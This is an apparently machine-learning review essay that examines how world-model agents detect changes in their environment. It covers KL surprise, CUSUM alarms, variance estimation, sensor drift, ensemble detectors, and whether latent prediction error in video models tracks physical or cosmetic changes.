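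In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) applied CUSUM with these values of k and h to a DreamerV3 agent controlling a simulated walking robot. KL surprise on single new transitions had proved too weak and noisy, so Yang used the KL surprise term of the training loss, read every 100 frames and standardised by the mean and standard deviation of recent readings. In three runs, the alarm came 200 to 1,000 frames after Yang doubled gravity, with no false alarms before the change. The delay is short, but the schedule Yang describes has only about 400 readings before the change, too few to show how often false alarms would occur over months of use.

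Yang's agent responded to the alarm by discarding old training data, but a real change doesn't always justify doing so. After gravity doubled, discarding the data worked much better than keeping it. When gravity rose by only 50%, an agent that kept its data recovered to its old return of about 900, while one that discarded it levelled off at about 716.

The baseline against which the loss is compared has to move, because the loss of an agent that is still learning changes even in a stable world. But a moving baseline also follows a slow change, so the test can miss it. Suppose the loss rises by half a standard deviation over every 100 readings. Yang's baseline averages 100 readings and trails the present by about 55 readings, so the score averages only about 0.27. Because this is less than the allowance of 0.5, the total tends to return to zero however far the loss eventually rises. Yang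 leaves gradual change to future work.

### When the expected size is wrong

The same thing can happen inside the model if its variance output continues to train after a change. If the door's errors stay at 0.5, training raises the predicted standard deviation from 0.1 towards 0.5, and z falls from 5 towards 1. The door's errors now count as noise, although its new behaviour may be regular and easy to learn. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* that this happens because the variance output is fitted to all the error that remains after the mean prediction, whatever its source.

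A high predicted variance also slows the learning that would correct the mistake. The loss changes the predicted mean μ in proportion to (y − μ)/σ², so when the predicted standard deviation σ grows from 0.1 to 0.5, the same error has 1/25 of its former influence. In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) trained a network with this loss on a simple sine curve with very little noise. After ten million updates, it still fitted part of the curve badly and predicted a high variance there. A network trained on plain squared error fitted the whole curve after 100,000 updates. In a dataset about a sliding object, the points that the network treated as noise recorded non-trivial physical interactions, and Seitzer and colleagues judged them the most important to predict correctly.

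Their remedy multiplies each point's loss by a power of its predicted variance, which restores some of the influence of badly predicted points. This helps the predicted mean adjust to the door's new behaviour, but the variance still rises meanwhile. Freezing the variance before deployment would keep z at 5.

A frozen variance estimate can also be too small. A large network can fit its training data almost perfectly, including the noise, and the loss then pushes the predicted variance towards zero. If the door's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 but the model predicts 0.01, an ordinary error of 0.1 gives a z of 10. Jordahn and colleagues avoid this by fitting the variance on data not used to train the mean. This corrects the estimate for conditions before the change, but Mavor-Parker and colleagues warn that predicted variances may be unreliable in situations unlike the training data,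 and a change can put an agent in such a situation.

Even with a well-fitted variance, a fault can make the total error smaller. In *How Uncertain Is My Action?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered the motor commands of simulated robots that planned with LeWorldModel. When a motor weakens, the robot moves less, and smaller movements are easier to predict. For the weakest faults, the variance-normalised error had an AUC of between 0.44 and 0.60, close to chance. Li and colleagues got better results by using the model to calculate how its prediction would shift if the commands were rotated or rescaled, and measuring only the error in those directions. Correcting the commands accordingly raised success on Push-T from 65% to 86%, compared with 87% without a fault. The method pools evidence from 50 episodes with the same fault, and someone has to specify in advance which kinds of fault to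 look for.

### Unexpected changes that do not matter

Even a good estimate of variance contains no information about the task. Suppose a model predicts the brightness of a grey wall with a standard deviation of 0.001, because the wall has always been the same colour. If someone repaints it and the brightness changes by 0.2, z is 200, forty times the door's, even though the robot can carry on exactly as before. A change that matters can also be hard to detect in a noisy signal. If a sensor has a standard deviation of 5 and its average reading shifts by 1, a typical z changes by only 0.2, even if the robot's balance depends on that sensor. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) also monitors errors in predicted reward, on the grounds that observation errors don't capture how a change affects performance.

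### Slow drift and a robot that falls before the alarm

Real sensors often go wrong gradually. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, studied this with four simulated robots: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. Each had a fixed policy and a small world model that predicted its next sensor readings. After 300 normal steps, Hong added a growing offset to the velocity readings for up to 700 more. The offset after t steps was ε × t, where ε set the speed of the drift.

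Three kinds of detector monitored the model's squared error. One standardised a running average of the error, one tested for an increase in the error's variance, and one checked whether the error exceeded the 95th or 99th percentile of its normal values. With all three, the share of episodes with an alarm rose steeply from near zero to near 100% as the drift, ε, increased. The value of ε at which this happened depended on the robot and the detector's settings, and ranged from about 0.0001 for Ant to 0.012 for Hopper. The rise was less clear on Walker2d because between 12% and 44% of episodes set off an alarm with almost no drift.

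A more accurate model did not lower the threshold. Larger networks predicted HalfCheetah's readings better, but their normal error also varied less, so the standardised error hardly changed. Hopper had the lowest normal error of the four robots but the highest threshold. Hong concludes that the threshold depends on how strongly the error responds to drift, which can't be inferred from the normal error.

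Hopper, which balances on one leg, also showed the most serious failure. At ε = 0.05 it fell after an average of 25 steps of drift. The detectors needed about 50 steps of data, and none had raised an alarm by then. Hopper is unstable and falls in about half of episodes even with almost no drift, but the drift made it fall sooner, too early for an alarm to help.

Hong's strongest claim is that periodic drift can't be detected at all. In this test the offset varied as ε × sin(2πt/100), and no detector responded at any ε up to 0.5. Hong explains that positive and negative offsets cancel over each cycle, so the prediction error contains no information about the drift. But the detectors monitored squared error, in which offsets of +0.3 and −0.3 both count as 0.09 and therefore don't cancel.

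The two kinds of drift also differ greatly in size at the same ε. The periodic offset never exceeds ε, while the linear one reaches 700ε by the end of a run. To support the claim, Hong compares the two on HalfCheetah at ε = 0.01, where the linear drift raised the power of the error signal about 200-fold and the periodic drift did not raise it. But the linear offset had reached 7 by the last step, while the periodic one never exceeded 0.01. Even if the whole periodic offset appeared in the prediction error, it would add an average of only 0.00005 to a normal error of 0.163, and a constant offset as small as the periodic one would have been just as hard to detect.

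Size doesn't explain every result. At ε = 0.5, the same calculation gives an average increase of 0.125, which is still nearly five times Hopper's normal error when spread over its 11 sensor readings. The alarm may have failed to go off because the offset changes by at most 0.03 per step. If the reading the model starts from and the one it has to predict are both wrong by nearly the same amount, most of the offset cancels within each prediction. The alarm would then miss changes because they are slow, not because they are periodic, and a faster oscillation should set it off, but Hong tested only one frequency.

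## How do pixel error, latent surprise and an ensemble detector compare when a game or robot is changed?

In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer and colleagues built a detector that raises an alarm when KL surprise exceeds a limit the world model computes for each frame, so no one has to choose a threshold by hand. They compared it with a pixel detector and an ensemble detector in altered Atari games, simulated robots and a grid maze.

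### A limit computed by the model

The agent uses DreamerV2, which predicts latent states in much the same way as DreamerV3. To judge whether the KL surprise at a new frame is too large, Zollicoffer and colleagues also run the model with parts of its input missing. They remove the history by replacing the recurrent state hₜ with an empty one, h₀. This gives four distributions over the same latent state:

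- B, from both the history and the image: q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)
- H, from the history alone: p(zₜ | hₜ)
- I, from the image alone: q(zₜ | h₀, xₜ)
- N, from neither: p(zₜ | h₀)

The detector stays silent as long as

KL(B ‖ H) ≤ KL(B ‖ N) − KL(B ‖ I)

The left side is the KL surprise. The right side measures how much closer the model gets to the best-informed distribution, B, with the image alone than with no input. In a familiar situation, the left side is small because the history predicts the frame well, and the right side is large because the image is easy to interpret.

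In the earlier example with two latent values, the surprise was about 0.02 nats when the block stopped as predicted and 2 nats when it slid past the target. Both times, the model gave the outcome in the frame a probability of 0.95 based on the history and image together. Suppose it gives that outcome 0.9 based on the image alone and 0.5 with no input. The limit is then 0.495 − 0.017 = 0.478 nats in both cases, so only the surprise from the sliding block exceeds it and sets off the alarm.

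A frame unlike anything in the training data can also lower the limit, because the image alone may lead to a worse estimate than no input. KL(B ‖ I) is then larger than KL(B ‖ N), which makes the right side negative. The left side is a KL divergence and can't be negative, so the alarm is certain to go off.

This limit needs no tuning, but it is not guaranteed to be in the right place. The proof of the inequality assumes a perfectly trained model whose surprise has fallen to zero, and even then the inequality holds only if the image is informative on average. KL divergence is also not a true distance, because the divergence from P to R can be larger than the sum of the divergences from P to Q and from Q to R. Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge that a frame may therefore violate the inequality when nothing has changed. Early in training, nearly every frame violates it. Neither side of the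 inequality contains a reward or a value, so the rule cannot give extra weight to changes that affect the task.

### The two rivals

The pixel detector, PP-Mare, compares two images decoded by the model's image head, one from the latent state predicted before a frame arrives and the other from the latent state updated with that frame. The score is the mean absolute difference between the two images. Because the score doesn't compare either image with the camera's frame, a new object that the image head can't draw may add little to it. Zollicoffer and colleagues tuned the threshold for each environment, from 0.5 for the game Freeway to 7 for a walking robot. In a maze with newly added lava, the scores with and without the lava overlapped so much that no threshold would have separated them.

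*Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) introduces the ensemble detector, RIQN (recurrent implicit quantile network). It has a separate network for each number in the observation. Each network uses the past values to draw samples of possible next values, so it can represent noise as well as a best guess. Five such models draw eight samples each, and the score is the average absolute distance between these 40 predictions and what actually happened. The score therefore measures prediction error, not how much the models disagree. A CUSUM test on these scores raises the alarm.

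Danesh and Fern built RIQN for robots and games with 4 to 28 sensor readings. Zollicoffer and colleagues applied it to much larger observations and adjusted its settings to handle them, so their comparison may understate how well RIQN can perform. According to *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a later ensemble detector called PEDM tied with RIQN on Danesh and Fern's own tests and clearly beat it on new tests with altered dynamics.

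### Results in games, robots and a maze

Zollicoffer and colleagues trained each agent until its policy was close to optimal, then stopped all learning. For each change, they ran 300 episodes, all of which included it. In Freeway, a game about getting a chicken across a busy road, the change happened at step 100.

The table shows some of the results. Each cell gives the average delay in steps, followed by the AUC. The last three rows give the false alarm rate in unchanged environments.

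| Change | KL surprise | Decoded pixels (PP-Mare) | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars turn black | ≤0.01; ≥0.99 | 1.8; ≥0.99 | 2.6; ≥0.99 |
| Freeway: cars become invisible | ≤0.01; ≥0.99 | 2.3; ≥0.99 | 2.9; 0.94 |
| Freeway: cars freeze | ≤0.01; 0.99 | 2.6; 0.93 | 0.5; 0.98 |
| Boxing: both boxers look the same | ≤0.01; ≥0.99 | 5.4; 0.86 | 103.1; 0.40 |
| Boxing: one arm stops working | 52.6; 0.71 | 22.5; 0.61 | 347.5; 0.51 |
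| Cartpole: weak image noise | 24.1; 0.85 | 61.3; 0.60 | 3.7; ≥0.99 |
| Cartpole: strong joint damping | 25.0; 0.77 | 94.5; 0.45 | 1.7; 0.52 |
| Quadruped: longer shins | 1.0; 0.91 | 1.0; 0.79 | 13.3; 0.81 |
| Quadruped: strong joint damping | 112.9; 0.51 | 52.9; 0.42 | 103.0; 0.49 |
| Walker: high friction | 5.9; ≥0.99 | 2.0; 0.96 | 13.6; 0.72 |
| No change: Atari average | ≤1% | ≤1% | 31% |
| No change: robot average | ≤1% | ≤1% | 28% |
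| No change: grid maze | ≤1% | 3% | 52% |

The AUCs for KL surprise are computed from the surprise alone, while the delays are for the complete rule, which includes the limit. KL surprise had or tied for the highest AUC on all twelve Atari changes, but the robot results were more mixed. RIQN took about 500 times as much computation as the KL rule on Atari and about 1,300 times as much on the robots, because it needs a score for every number in the observation.

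### Which of these changes mattered?

The KL rule flagged all three Freeway changes immediately, but its alarm doesn't indicate which change occurred, which limits its use to an agent deciding what to do next. Black cars drive exactly as before, so the best way to cross the road is the same. Invisible cars make crossing more dangerous, while frozen cars make it easier.

Other model designs did not change this. In a diffusion model that predicts images directly, the pixel comparison detected all three Freeway changes almost immediately, with AUCs of about 0.98. In IRIS, a transformer world model, the KL rule detected the recolouring best, with an AUC of 0.88 and a delay of 2.8 steps, and the frozen cars worst, with an AUC of 0.68 and a delay of 13.4 steps.

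In Boxing, too, the KL rule reacted immediately when the two boxers were drawn alike, but took 53 steps to flag a disabled arm. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), the source of the altered Atari games, measured the effect of losing an arm. Agents trained with PPO, which has no world model, scored 90.9 in normal Boxing and 1.9 with one arm. After retraining with one arm, they scored 82.2. A different policy could therefore have recovered most of the loss, so a prompt alarm would have been valuable. The pixel detector took only 22.5 steps to flag the disabled arm, but its false alarm rate in Boxing was 4%, and a detector that fired at random on 4% of steps would take 24 steps on average.

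Recolouring isn't always harmless to the agent, though. When every car in Freeway was given the same colour, Delfosse and colleagues' PPO agents dropped from 31.4 to 24.6 points, while a few human players who had practised on the original improved from 21.7 to 29.3. Agents trained on the recoloured version scored 32.7, so the game had not become harder. The original agents had apparently learned to rely on the colours. An alarm would have been useful as a warning that they might misread the screen, not that the traffic had changed.

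In Pong, PPO agents learned to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, because the two usually move together. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent stand still after each return, the agents' average score fell from 16.0 to −12.6, while human scores hardly changed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested variations of 17 games and found large drops in performance for every type of agent, although most of the variations were designed to be no harder for people. Whether a change matters therefore depends on what the policy has learned to use, which someone watching the game may not be able to tell. Zollicoffer and colleagues do not report how much their DreamerV2 agents' scores fell, so we can't tell from their results which alarms flagged changes that hurt the agents' performance.

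The entropy of the policy, which is high when the agent spreads probability over many actions, would not have helped either. Zollicoffer and colleagues found that it was only weakly related to surprise. When the world changes, the model's surprise can therefore rise without the policy's entropy rising.

### Changes in movement are harder to detect

The clearest failure is on the quadruped with damped joints. Damping resists every movement of the legs, so it should matter to a robot whose task is to run. The AUC of KL surprise was 0.51 for both the weaker and the stronger damping, and neither pixel error nor the ensemble detector did better. The KL rule took 90 steps to flag the weaker damping and 113 to flag the stronger, compared with 99 for a detector that fired at random on 1% of steps.

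This is probably because each frame still looks like a normal picture of a running robot. After a few slow frames, the model's memory can also adjust and predict more slow movement. Longer shins are visible in the first frame, and the KL rule flagged them after one step. Some changes in dynamics were still detected. High friction gave an AUC of at least 0.99 on the walking robot, and reversing the agent's movement commands in the maze gave 0.99.

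Danesh and Fern's original tests show the same imbalance with sensor readings instead of images, and they did measure reward. In all seven environments, changes to the dynamics, such as wind or stronger gravity, lowered the reward more on average than faulty sensors did. But the dynamics changes were harder to detect. Averaged over four types of predictor, the AUC was between 0.92 and 0.96 for sensor faults and between 0.77 and 0.83 for dynamics changes. The experimenters chose the size of each change, so the pattern may not hold for every wind or fault.

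The difference persists with newer detectors. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft. PEDM did best overall, with an average AUC of 0.87. Its networks use the agent's action to predict the next state, and its score is the distance from the real next state to the closest of many sampled predictions, so an outcome close to any of those predictions adds little to the score. A detector based on disagreement among an ensemble's members had an average AUC of 0.72.

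Mittag and colleagues added four kinds of sensor corruption to recordings of normal flights, so the corruption had no effect on the landing. For all four kinds, the best detector reached an AUC of at least 0.997. When they altered the spacecraft's movement only on steps when the agent fired the main engine, which it needs to land, the best detector reached only 0.64.

### When RIQN was faster

RIQN raised the alarm sooner than the KL rule in several robot tests. With weak image noise, it was faster and had a higher AUC on all four robots. On Cartpole, where a cart has to balance a pole, RIQN took 3.7 steps, compared with 24.1 for the KL rule, and separated noisy from normal frames almost perfectly. A detector that checks each observed number can pick up a faint disturbance that an encoder may largely filter out, although an agent may not need to know about noise that its encoder removes.

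RIQN took only 1.7 steps to flag stronger joint damping in Cartpole, but its AUC was 0.52, close to chance, and its false alarm rate on the unchanged Cartpole was 68%. If that rate counts steps, as Danesh and Fern's does, random alarms at the same rate would have a delay of about half a step.

RIQN's false alarm rate was never below 5% on the robots. Danesh and Fern had already found rates of around 10% in their own tests, which they considered orders of magnitude too high for practical use.

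### An unfamiliar place can look like a changed one

A model's surprise can also be high for something that has always been there. Zollicoffer and colleagues showed this in a maze where the agent fetches a key, opens a door and walks to a goal on the right. In training, the agent always started on the left and soon learned to head straight for the goal, so its model had almost no training data showing the door from the other side.

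They then disabled the goal, so the agent could reach it without finishing the task. Only transitions involving this fake goal counted as changes. But the agent could now turn around and see the back of the open door, and the KL detector flagged that too. Its accuracy was 0.49, against 0.46 for decoded pixels and 0.21 for RIQN. Zollicoffer and colleagues then trained an agent from both sides of the maze, so that the back of the door was familiar to it but the fake goal was still unexpected. The KL detector's accuracy rose to 0.91.

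This makes the low false alarm rates in the table less convincing. They come from runs of the trained policy, and a good policy keeps to its usual route, avoiding places the world model hasn't learned. Anything that pushes the agent off that route, even a harmless detour, can produce surprise when the game or robot hasn't changed. Broader training reduces the problem, but someone has to guess in advance where the agent might end up.

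### Should an agent learn from a surprising observation or ignore it?

After an alarm, the agent still has to decide what to do with the observation that caused it. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, a 2026 computer vision conference paper by Zollicoffer and colleagues, treats surprise as a reason to discard observations. The agent first calculates the KL surprise for each of its sensors. It then switches the sensors off one by one, starting with the most surprising, and acts on whichever latent state produced the least surprise. The researchers blanked out sensors at random during training, because a missing sensor would otherwise be surprising too.

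The method was tested in CARLA, a driving simulator, with up to five sensors corrupted by noise, glare, jitter or delay and at least one always left intact. The agent that discarded sensors with surprising readings generally scored higher than agents that did not, especially as more sensors were corrupted.

With a single camera, the agent can instead reject a frame and continue from its model's prediction. The main version reconstructs the frame with the history removed, and rejects it if the reconstruction error is more than five standard deviations from its normal average. It doesn't use KL surprise. On the oiled table, this test would probably accept a sharp picture of a block in the wrong place, because it is still an ordinary picture of a block. A test based on KL surprise might reject the frame, and the robot would then plan as if the block had stopped where the model predicted.

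Zollicoffer and colleagues also tried using KL surprise to decide which camera frames to reject. With 75% of the frames corrupted, the agent's average score on a four-lane road ranged from 72 to 276 across five kinds of corruption. With a classifier trained to recognise Gaussian noise instead, the agent averaged 572 on that noise but below zero on colour fringing, jitter and glare. Surprise was the more general test, though the scores varied widely between runs.

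All of these corruptions are faults in what the agent observes, so ignoring them is the right response. A smaller experiment in the survival game Crafter included changes to the world itself. In one version all the grass turned bright yellow, and in another some cows attacked like zombies. Removing surprising views of the game one by one worked best for the yellow grass, while relying on a single view tended to work better for the attacking cows. Using a single view made the agent's behaviour more predictable, but an agent that only discards surprising views has not learned that cows can be dangerous.

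Domberg and Schildbach made the opposite choice in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*. Their DreamerV3 agent starts retraining its world model and policy when its error in predicted observations or rewards moves more than three standard deviations from a running average. It excludes data from before the change, since the old dynamics may no longer apply. The risk is the reverse of the one in CARLA. If glare on the lens causes the error, the agent may retrain mainly to predict the glare.

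Domberg and Schildbach tried it on a model car that had learned to drive in simulation. On the real track, the observation error surged and the car began to crash. After about 40,000 steps of retraining, it earned roughly the same reward as in simulation. They then put socks on the rear wheels to reduce their grip. The car sometimes spun out in corners and its reward fell by about 20%, but the average observation error hardly changed. The error in the car's predicted rate of turning rose sharply, but averaging it with the errors in the other readings hid the increase. After about 10,000 more steps, the car had learned to avoid skidding by driving slightly slower, which it could not have done by rejecting the surprising readings.

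## Does latent error respond to physical changes and ignore cosmetic ones?

When a farm robot's camera films thousands of leaves moving in the wind, a model that predicts pixels has to predict where every leaf will be, so its error is large even when nothing has gone wrong. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) notes that training VideoMAEv2 to fill in missing pixels directly encourages it to keep visual detail. A joint-embedding model predicts only the encoding of the next frame, and training can adjust the encoder as well as the predictor. If the encoder leaves out the positions of the leaves, the predictor no longer has to predict them and the loss falls. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) describes the intended result as an encoder that captures how objects move and ignores surface details irrelevant to prediction. Latent error should therefore rise when an object moves in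 an impossible way and hardly change when the object changes colour.

Training rewards the encoder for discarding what the predictor can't predict, but a colour that stays the same throughout a video is easy to predict, so the prediction loss gives the encoder no reason to drop it. LeWorldModel's protection against collapse also rewards encodings that differ between training clips. A model trained only on videos where blocks keep their colour may therefore produce a large error when a block changes colour.

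### A test from infant research

Infants can't say what they expect, so psychologists measure how long infants look at a scene. In a violation-of-expectation test, an infant sees two scenes that differ in one event. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen and either comes out the other side or never reappears. If infants look longer at the impossible scene, researchers infer that the infants expected the hidden ball to continue to exist.

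Tests of models use prediction error in place of looking time. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA, which learned from ordinary videos by predicting the encodings of hidden parts. V-JEPA takes no actions as input, so it predicts what an onlooker would see. Garrido and colleagues defined surprise as the model's latent error over the next few frames, measured as a sum of absolute differences. They averaged surprise over each video and counted the model as correct if the impossible video in a pair had the higher average, so guessing would be right half the time.

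V-JEPA was correct for 98% of the pairs in IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes that test the principles that objects persist, keep their shape and move continuously. It scored 66% on GRASP, which covers more physical principles, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses real footage. VideoMAEv2 did only slightly better than untrained networks. Even a version of V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of video scored above 70% on every principle in IntPhys.

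V-JEPA's results on GRASP varied with the type of event. It scored 98% on whether an unsupported object should fall, compared with 58% for untrained networks. It had no significant advantage over them on sudden colour changes, objects passing through each other, or objects that stayed still when hit. The colour result is what one would expect if latent error ignores appearance, but the other two failures involve contact between objects, which a robot pushing a block needs to predict. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such contact is too rare in the training videos for the model to learn it well.

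*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder with realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. It also grouped the videos in fours. In one group, a ball rolls down a path, with or without a brick in its way, and either changes direction or continues straight. Only the change of direction is possible with the brick, and only the straight path is possible without it. A model that has a higher error for one of the two movements, whether or not the brick is there, gets one pair right and the other wrong.

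| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Cosmos | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| People | not in this comparison | 96.4% |

V-JEPA did no better than VideoMAEv2 on the harder test, although the table gives each model's best result from about a dozen settings. Bordes and colleagues suggest that the models' short memory is part of the reason. The IntPhys results also weaken the case that success depends on discarding visual detail. Cosmos scored almost as well as V-JEPA 2, yet it predicts in a latent space designed for regenerating images. Bordes and colleagues therefore class it as a pixel predictor.

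### Teleported and recoloured objects

Maes and colleagues compared a physical change with a cosmetic one in three environments: TwoRoom, Push-T and a task in which a simulated robot arm moves a cube. Partway through a run, an object either jumped to a random position or changed colour. LeWorldModel's latent error rose sharply after the jump in all three environments (p < 0.01). After the colour change, the rise was smaller and not statistically significant.

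This is the most direct evidence that latent error responds more to physical changes than to changes in appearance, but it has limits. Maes and colleagues plot the errors but do not give a number for the colour effect, and a non-significant rise does not prove that colour had no effect. In Push-T, they moved both the pusher and the block but recoloured only the block. The errors of two other latent models, PLDM and DINO-WM, responded significantly to both kinds of change in TwoRoom and Push-T, so predicting encodings is not enough to make a model ignore colour.

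Hristov and colleagues found that LeWorldModel reacts strongly to colour too. They tested it on Push-T along with DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, which share an image encoder but have different predictors. In one condition, they kept the real outcome but reversed the action given to the model. In another, they shifted a frame's colours by enough to change the pixels about as much as the action did. The colour shift raised the average error of all three models more than the reversed action did, by a factor of 16 for DINO-WM and 6 for JEPA-WM.

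The choice of colour also affects the error. Hristov and colleagues turned the block either blue, like the pusher, or orange, changing the pixels by almost exactly the same amount. When only the final frame was recoloured, LeWorldModel's error was higher for blue in 233 of 256 episodes. The average difference was 0.49, more than the 0.38 added by fully reversing the action. The model made the same prediction for both colours, so the difference came from how the encoder represented the final frame. Blue may increase the error more because it normally identifies the pusher. Maes and colleagues appear to have tested only one new colour, so their result may differ with another.

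LeWorldModel's error also rises with changes in appearance outdoors. *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations* (Khan, 2026) trained it on about 31,000 frames from a farm robot. A sudden jump in brightness raised its error by 0.114 compared with normal clips, and a colour swap raised it by 0.092. The average rise across these two changes and two impossible movements, teleportation and reversed video, was 0.067. If all four count equally in that average, the impossible movements raised the error by an average of only about 0.03. On a second dataset from other environments, the same calculation gives a larger rise for the impossible movements than for the changes in appearance.

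When Khan added depth images to training, the reaction to brightness jumps more than doubled, to 0.247. Khan interprets this as better physical understanding, because daylight doesn't normally change abruptly between frames. That is a reasonable meaning of surprise, but it isn't the one needed to tell whether a robot's usual movements will still work.

Applying a colour change to a whole clip avoids a sudden change partway through. Hristov and colleagues tested this with V-JEPA 2 on 192 videos of objects colliding, toppling and being pushed by water. Shifting the hue or darkening the picture throughout a clip lowered the average error by about 0.003. Replacing a clip with one frame repeated 16 times raised it by about 0.028, even though nothing in the repeated frame moves. In this version of the test, the encoder processes the whole clip before the model makes its prediction, so the result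 may not apply to an agent that sees only the past. It still shows that a cosmetic change can raise or lower latent error.

### A sphere above a platform or a gap

The clearest test of whether latent error follows physical law also comes from Hristov and colleagues. They rendered a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or a platform with a gap in it. In both settings, the sphere either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. Stopping is physically possible only on the solid platform, and falling further is possible only through the gap. Each of the two movements is identical across the settings.

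V-JEPA 2 received the first second of each clip and predicted the encodings of the next three seconds. The 256 versions of the scene varied in the sphere's size, colour and position and in the camera angle. Hristov and colleagues chose an alarm threshold using 24 other versions and applied it unchanged.

| | Solid platform | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful outcome | sphere stops | sphere falls |
| Impossible outcome | sphere falls | sphere stops |
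| Average error, impossible minus lawful | −0.0067 | +0.0069 |
| Lawful clips flagged | 100% | 38% |
| Impossible clips missed | 46% | 1% |
| AUC | 0.08 | 0.88 |

Stopping had the higher average error in both settings. The signal therefore seems to work well over the gap, where stopping is impossible, but to rank the outcomes incorrectly on the solid platform. Someone who tested only the gap would have concluded that the model understood support. Shifting the hue by 30 degrees throughout the clips did not correct the ranking on the platform.

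Across both settings, the threshold had a balanced accuracy of 53.9%. This is the average of the shares of lawful and impossible clips it classified correctly, so guessing would score 50%. The threshold wrongly flagged about 69% of the lawful clips as impossible, including every clip of a sphere landing normally on the solid platform. Another threshold would probably do little better, because the AUC for the two settings combined was 0.499.

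The experiment narrows down why stopping produces more error, but does not explain it. Within each setting, both outcomes share the same opening frames, so the model makes a single prediction and the errors differ only because the outcomes have different encodings. Even above a solid platform, the prediction was usually closer to the encoding of a falling sphere. This is consistent with V-JEPA's weak results on objects passing through each other. The test covers one model and one family of simulated scenes, so it can't show how often latent error is higher for a possible outcome than for an impossible one in other models or scenes. But even one clear case shows that a high latent error does not by itself mean that something impossible has happened.

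### Physical information, use of actions and physical surprise

Three claims about these models are easy to confuse but require separate evidence: that the latent state contains physical information, that the predictor uses the action, and that the prediction error measures physical surprise.

There is good evidence that latent states contain physical information. Researchers test this with linear probes, simple models trained to predict a property from the encodings, with the encoder held fixed. Maes and colleagues used linear probes on LeWorldModel's encodings of Push-T frames, and the estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with the block's true position and 0.90 with its true angle.

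Whether an event is possible is much harder to read from a model's encodings. Hristov and colleagues used probes on V-JEPA 2's encodings of IntPhys 2 videos. The probes classified events as possible or impossible with about 58% accuracy, where chance is 50%. They identified which of four versions of a video the model had seen (the original, one with shifted hue, one darkened or one with recoloured objects) with about 98% accuracy, where chance is 25%. On the original videos alone, accuracy on physics fell to 55%, which was not significantly higher than that of a probe given only simple colour and motion statistics. Probes in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) did better, classifying physical plausibility with 70% accuracy from the best layer of a video model.

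There is also good evidence that the predictor uses the action. LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM all had higher errors when Hristov and colleagues reversed the action and kept the outcome the same. A robot with one of these models could therefore detect that its motors had started to respond differently. But a new colour also raises the error, so a high error alone would not show that the motors were the cause.

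Only the third claim would justify using latent error to detect changes in physics, and that claim has the weakest support. Latent error separates possible from impossible events in IntPhys and responds to teleportation in LeWorldModel's three environments. However, it performs close to chance on IntPhys 2, and the solid platform result contradicts the claim.

A model can encode physical information that barely affects its error, because the error adds up differences across the whole encoding, including any part that represents colour. Hristov and colleagues measured how far different changes moved V-JEPA 2's encodings, as a percentage of the typical distance between unrelated videos. In the first layer they measured, a change of hue moved the encoding by 57% of that distance, while the difference between a possible and an impossible event moved it by less than 1%. In the final layer, the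 figures were 8% and 2%. Colour had less influence there, as the argument for latent prediction would suggest, but the change of hue still moved the encoding about four times as far as the physical difference did.

VideoMAEv2 showed a similar reduction, so the reduction doesn't require training on encodings instead of pixels. These distances also may not explain the errors. When Hristov and colleagues used them to predict the error differences in the sphere experiment, the distances added almost nothing to what scene type and simple image statistics already predicted. Measuring the error only around the object involved might reduce the influence of the rest of the scene.

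### Comparing pairs instead of setting a threshold

A fixed threshold is arguably an unfair test of latent error, because some scenes are harder to predict for reasons unrelated to physical law, such as a cluttered background. In a matched pair, both videos have the same background, so its effect on the error largely cancels.

In the IntPhys pairs that tested whether hidden objects persist, the impossible event raised the average surprise of Garrido and colleagues' model by about 0.008. Surprise on the possible videos averaged about 0.56, with a standard deviation of 0.016 across videos. The increase from the impossible event was only half that standard deviation, so it is easy to miss in a single video but clear when the rest of the scene is held constant.

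On a larger set of test videos, the largest V-JEPA model ranked fewer than 1% of pairs wrongly. When Garrido and colleagues used the same measure to compare possible and impossible videos without pairing them, the error rate was 37% to 39%, depending on the principle tested. Using the highest surprise in each video instead of the average reduced the error rate to between 19% and 30%, slightly better than people's 24% to 38%. Averaging over the whole video dilutes the surprise from a brief violation, which can still determine the maximum.

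*GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, 2026) encoded each frame with image models never trained on video, then measured how smoothly the encodings changed from frame to frame. By combining four such models, it identified the impossible video in 93.3% of IntPhys 2 pairs. The videos therefore contain a usable signal that V-JEPA 2's error largely misses, although this measure is not the error of a learned world model.

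However, pairing the outcomes doesn't fix the result on the solid platform. The impossible outcome had the lower average error even though both outcomes had the same opening frames and were compared with the same prediction. The defenders' reply explains why one threshold may not work across different scenes, but not why the impossible outcome had the lower error here.

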